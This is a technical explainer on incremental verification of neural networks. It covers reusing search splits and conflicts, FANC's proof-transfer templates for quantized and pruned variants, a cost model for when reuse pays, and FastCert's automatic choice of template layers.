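A conflict found in the reference network may not hold for a variant, because conflicts depend on the weights. Suppose x ranges over [0, 1], one neuron is on when x is at least 0.6, and another is on when x is at most 0.55. They cannot both be on, so the verifier records that combination as a conflict. If retraining moves the first neuron's threshold to 0.5, both neurons are on when x is between 0.5 and 0.55. A verifier that reused the old conflict would skip those inputs, and if the variant violated the property only there, the verifier would wrongly report that the property holds.

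IVAN avoids this problem because it reuses only the way the search divided the verification task, and checks each part with the new weights. Conflicts can also carry over to a variant, but the verifier first has to confirm that each one holds there. In *MUC-G4*, reusing conflicts this way worked better after quantization than after pruning.

A project at POSTECH, a South Korean university, aims to build a database of such conflicts for use across similar networks. Raw conflicts are often too specific to be useful, so *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* (project page, October 2025) describes a step that would reduce each one to the few neuron states that caused it. The researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this, and the page gives no speedup figures.

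## Proof transfer: reusing intermediate bounds as templates

IVAN, the method from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuses a search tree, so it needs a verifier that splits the problem into subproblems. Many fast verifiers make only one pass and build no search tree, but they compute bounds at every layer, and a later proof can reuse those bounds.

A template is a reusable set of values at a hidden layer for which the verifier has already proved the property. If a new computation's bounds at that layer lie inside the template, the remaining layers can't produce a violation, and the verifier can stop there.

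### Many input regions around one image

Templates were first used on a single network. Suppose we want to prove that a 2 × 2 sticker, placed anywhere on a 28 × 28 image of a digit, never changes the network's answer. The sticker fits in 27 × 27 = 729 positions, and the verifier has to check one input region for each. A different set of pixels varies in each region, but all the regions contain the original image, and their bounds tend to become more similar in deeper layers.

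*Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates to exploit this overlap. The verifier can create them while it works through the regions or prepare them in advance from a dataset. On fully connected networks, templates made verification 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast. In convolutional networks, the method could place a template only after the last convolutional layer, which left few layers to skip.

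A template is usually a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, even when the verifier uses zonotopes. Checking whether one box lies inside another takes two comparisons per neuron, which is far less work than passing a zonotope through a layer.

For example, suppose two hidden neurons receive a = 5x₁ + 5x₂ and b = 5x₁ − 5x₂, and the correct class leads by 3·ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). The template with a in [0.5, 3.5] and b in [−2, 1] is valid because the lead is at least 3 · 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 everywhere in it. In the input region with x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4], a lies in [1.5, 2.5] and b in [−2, −1]. Both ranges fit inside the template, so the verifier can finish the proof for this region without analyzing the output layer.

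### Moving a template to a variant

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended template reuse to quantized and pruned networks. Its tool, FANC, creates the templates on the reference network and adapts them to each variant.

The method creates templates by dividing the image into square blocks. For each block, it searches for a large change to the pixels that provably leaves the reference network's answer correct, then stores the resulting bounds at the chosen layer as a box. Several templates per image are useful because some may fail on the variant.

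Weight changes can break the method in two places:

- **The earlier layers** now produce different bounds, which may fall outside the template.
- **The later layers** now treat the template differently, so the old proof that it is safe no longer counts.

In this example, the first layer, template, input region and image come from the paper, and the other numbers are made up. Suppose the variant computes b = 5x₁ − 6x₂ and leaves a unchanged. In the region above, b now ranges over [−2.4, −1.3], which extends below the template's range for b.

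FANC fixes this with a guess that takes little compute. It runs the original image through the variant's first layers, draws a small box around the result, and widens the template just enough to include that box. In this example, the image is (0.05, 0.35), and the variant has a = 2 and b = −1.85 there. A box extending 0.6 in each direction widens the template's range for b to [−2.45, 1], and the region fits inside the template again.

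The guess proves nothing, so FANC then passes each widened template through the variant's own later layers. If the lead is now 2.9·ReLU(a) − 1.1·ReLU(b), it is at least 1.45 − 1.1 = 0.35, and the template is valid. If it is 2·ReLU(a) − 1.2·ReLU(b), the lower bound is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and FANC discards the template. (The variant is still correct on the region, where a is at least 1.5 and the second ReLU is off. The template was simply too generous.)

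When no valid template contains a region's bounds, the verifier continues to the output as usual. A bad template therefore wastes time but can't cause a false proof, and FANC proves at least as many properties as the verifier it is built on.

### Changes in only some layers

What the verifier has to redo depends on where the weights changed. If only layers before the template changed, the template is still valid, and the verifier only has to compute the new bounds and compare them with the template. If only later layers changed, each region's bounds at the template are the same as before, but the verifier has to check again that the template is valid.

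In the extreme case, only the last layer changes. All the earlier bounds are still correct, so a verifier that saved them needs no template and has just one layer to compute. Wei and Liu (2021) included this kind of reuse in a framework for re-verifying networks as their weights or input regions change. The framework also avoids repeating old splits and tolerates changes too small to invalidate the earlier result. They report speedups of up to 100x, the maximum over several kinds of change. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as covering relatively small networks with changes to the last layer.

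In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan studied the same problem for driving systems. According to Ugare and colleagues, Cheng and Yan's method handles only the fully connected layers at the end of a network.

### When reuse pays

Das and colleagues give a simple cost model, which needs only a small change to cover variants. Count time in layers, and assume that every layer takes equally long. Let the network have L layers, with m templates at layer k and r regions to verify. Let ρ be the match rate, meaning the share of regions whose bounds fit inside a valid template, and let t be the time it takes to compare one region with all the templates. The average time per region is then

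k + t + (1 − ρ)(L − k) + m(L − k)/r.

The terms are the layers before the template, the comparison, the remaining layers for regions that don't match, and each region's share of the work of revalidating the templates. Without templates, the time is L. (On the reference network, the last term would instead be the cost of creating the templates, which takes several passes for each one.)

Here is a case that gains time. A seven-layer network has 16 templates at layer 2, there are 729 regions, 90 percent of them match, and the comparison takes as long as half a layer. The average is

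2 + 0.5 + 0.1 · 5 + 16 · 5/729 ≈ 3.1 layers,

a speedup of about 2.3. Now let only 1 percent match. The third term rises to 4.95 and the total to about 7.6 layers, so verification is 8 percent slower than without templates.

The break-even match rate in this example is about 12 percent. At layer 6, it would be 52 percent, because a match there saves only one layer. Later layers tend to have higher match rates, so the best place for a template balances the match rate against the number of layers a match saves.

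The number of regions matters just as much. With 10 regions instead of 729, revalidating 16 templates would add work equal to 8 layers per region, and even a 90 percent match rate would leave verification much slower than before. Ugare and colleagues got no overall speedup for the most common robustness property, in which every pixel may change a little, because it gives only one region per image and the revalidation work can't be shared across regions.

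### Quantized variants

FANC's experiments used four image classifiers and DeepZ, a zonotope verifier that makes one pass without splitting. The fully connected networks have seven layers of 200 neurons. The table shows the speedup for 2 × 2 patches on 25 images, with the match rate in brackets:

| Network | 16-bit floating point | 16-bit integers | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.25 (99%) | 2.24 (99%) | 2.63 (91%) |
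| MNIST, convolutional | 1.41 (71%) | 1.40 (70%) | 1.34 (68%) |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.64 (88%) | 1.47 (86%) | 1.13 (54%) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.41 (59%) | 1.39 (53%) | 1.28 (46%) |

Quantizing to 8 bits usually lowered both the match rate and the speedup. The drop was largest for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network. After widening, 54 percent of its templates were valid on the 16-bit variants and 28 percent on the 8-bit one. When three random pixels could take any value, the speedup at 8 bits was 1, so the templates saved no time.

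The fully connected MNIST network, by contrast, has a higher speedup at 8 bits despite fewer matches. It isn't clear why, and the running-time model can't explain it. The model also predicts a maximum speedup of 7/2 = 3.5 for this network with templates at layer 2, but the measured speedup reached 4.1 when some pixels could be brightened. Layers probably don't all take equally long. A zonotope gains noise terms as it passes through the network, so skipping the later layers saves more time than their number suggests.

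Widening the templates helped considerably. The overall speedup was 1.5 with it and 1.26 without.

The quantized networks convert their weights back to floating-point numbers before calculating, so these results cover quantized weights but not quantized activations.

### How much the reference network contributes

The speedups above exclude the time needed to create the templates, on the grounds that this work was already done when the reference network was verified. Creating them takes about 11 seconds per image for the fully connected MNIST network. Verifying the 16-bit floating-point variant against patches takes 31 seconds without templates and 14 with transferred ones.

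An engineer could also ignore the reference and create new templates on the variant. If that took another 11 seconds and the new templates matched equally well, the total would be roughly 25 seconds, for a speedup of about 1.2 instead of 2.25. Part of the gain therefore comes from sharing work among hundreds of regions on the same network, which needs no reference. The reference saves the time needed to build new templates for each variant.

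Verifying one reference and one variant, including template creation, was 0.99 to 2.35 times as fast as verifying both networks from scratch. These speedups therefore include the gain from sharing work within the reference.

### Pruned variants

For pruning, Ugare and colleagues removed the smallest weights in steps of 10 percent and checked 2 × 2 patches on 10 images. In the convolutional networks, they pruned only the fully connected layers. The speedups again exclude template creation:

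| Weights pruned | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 30% | 2.75 | 1.53 | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 2.78 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

The first row is the reference network, where all the gain comes from sharing templates among regions. Pruning can preserve or reduce that gain but not increase it, and the two fully connected networks lose it for different reasons.

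On MNIST, the templates abruptly stop working when pruning increases from 60 to 70 percent. Verification time with templates rises from 11 seconds to 26, while the time without them hardly changes. On CIFAR-10, verification with templates takes about 42 seconds at almost every level of pruning. The speedup declines because verification without templates gets faster, from 81 seconds to 49, as one would expect if pruning makes a network easier to verify.

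So a falling speedup can mean either that the proof transfers badly or that the variant has less need of a transferred proof.

Ugare and colleagues propose a quick test for whether transfer is worth trying. The test runs some ordinary inputs through both networks, compares the values at each layer, and takes the largest relative difference. On the fully connected MNIST network, this difference was 0.10 just before the speedup dropped and 0.16 just after. But the convolutional MNIST network still had a speedup of 1.48 at 0.16, so a threshold learned on one network may not suit another.

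### The 2026 study of the limits

All four of FANC's networks had undergone certified training against patches. Ugare and colleagues left out ordinarily trained networks because the verifier could rarely prove anything about them. Das and colleagues therefore asked how much the benefit of templates depends on the training method, the dataset, the layer and the kind of perturbation. They examined many regions around one image on one unmodified network, so they measured proof sharing between inputs rather than transfer to a modified network.

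Their first experiment used 12 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained one network in the standard way, one with adversarial training, and four with methods that aim for provable robustness. They took 100 images per network and, in the main test, 1,000 regions per image. In each region, between 1 and 30 random pixels could vary. They measured how many regions fitted inside a single template at each layer.

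Match rates were very low at the first layer of most networks and rose in later layers. They were generally higher after certified training, but not uniformly. At layer 2 on MNIST, the rate was about 80 percent for one certified method and below 60 percent for another. With standard or adversarial training on CIFAR-10, match rates were low at every layer. Patches and small rotations gave similar patterns.

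### Why some regions cannot share a template

Das and colleagues explain this in terms of unstable neurons, those whose range crosses zero. A neuron that is unstable in one region is also unstable in any template that contains that region, so a template for many regions has all of their unstable neurons.

Suppose each of 20 regions has 10 unstable neurons in a layer of 200. A template for all the regions has to treat only 10 neurons as unstable if they are the same 10 every time, but all 200 if no two regions share an unstable neuron. Each unstable neuron adds approximation error in the layers that follow, so the verifier will probably fail to prove the property for a template with all 200 unstable.

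Their measure, *jointly stable neurons*, is the percentage of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a given fraction of the regions. When neurons must be stable in all 20 regions, it is 95 percent in the first case and zero in the second. In the experiments, layers with more jointly stable neurons nearly always had higher match rates.

But high joint stability doesn't guarantee a match. A neuron that ranges over [1, 2] in one region and [8, 9] in another is stable in both, yet a template built around the first range won't contain the second. This may explain why few regions matched in the early layers of the standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, even though joint stability was high there.

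### Choosing the layers automatically

Das and colleagues then built FastCert, which decides where to put templates. For each image, it tries one, two or four templates at each promising layer on 200 sample regions. It keeps a layer only if the match rate exceeds the break-even rate from the cost model. If no layer qualifies, it verifies without templates.

The test was to prove that changing any three pixels can't alter the classification. The tools that generate the regions bundle many three-pixel sets into larger ones, sometimes of more than 100 pixels, because a proof for a large set covers every smaller set inside it. Each network had 10 images with 75,000 regions each. The comparison was the earlier fixed policy of one template at each of layers 2 and 3. These are some of the results with DeepZ and one of the two generators:

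| Dataset and training | Fixed policy: match rate | Fixed policy: speedup | FastCert: match rate | FastCert: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified, large | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| MNIST, certified, convolutional | 68.4% | 1.08 | 72.0% | 1.06 |
| MNIST, standard | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, certified, large | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
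| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.0% | 0.92 | 10.2% | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

On the adversarially trained MNIST network, a better choice of layers and templates raised the match rate from almost zero to 89 percent. The speedup is still only 1.17x, presumably because most matches come late in the network. The convolutional network has the same limitation, since about 70 percent of its regions match, but only at the last few layers, where there is little work left to skip.

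FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy across all 48 combinations of network, generator and type of bounds. Where templates were useless, the fixed policy slowed verification by an average of 10.1 percent. FastCert slowed it by an average of 1.6 percent, because it took time to find out that the templates did not help.

### What carries over to modified networks

The unstable-neuron explanation should also apply to proof transfer, although Das and colleagues didn't test it there. A transferred template has to contain the variant's bounds, so it must be unstable wherever the variant is. If the regions around an image have little in common on the reference, changing the weights is unlikely to make them more alike. An engineer could therefore measure the match rate on the reference first, and skip transfer if that rate is close to zero.

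A high match rate on the reference is much weaker evidence. The fully connected MNIST network in the FANC experiments had a speedup of 2.8 before pruning and none at 80 percent pruning, so the variant's own match rate needs checking too. FastCert's sampling step could do this with the transferred templates, using a few hundred partial passes through the variant. That adds little work when there are 75,000 regions to verify, but with 729 it would use up much of the time saved.
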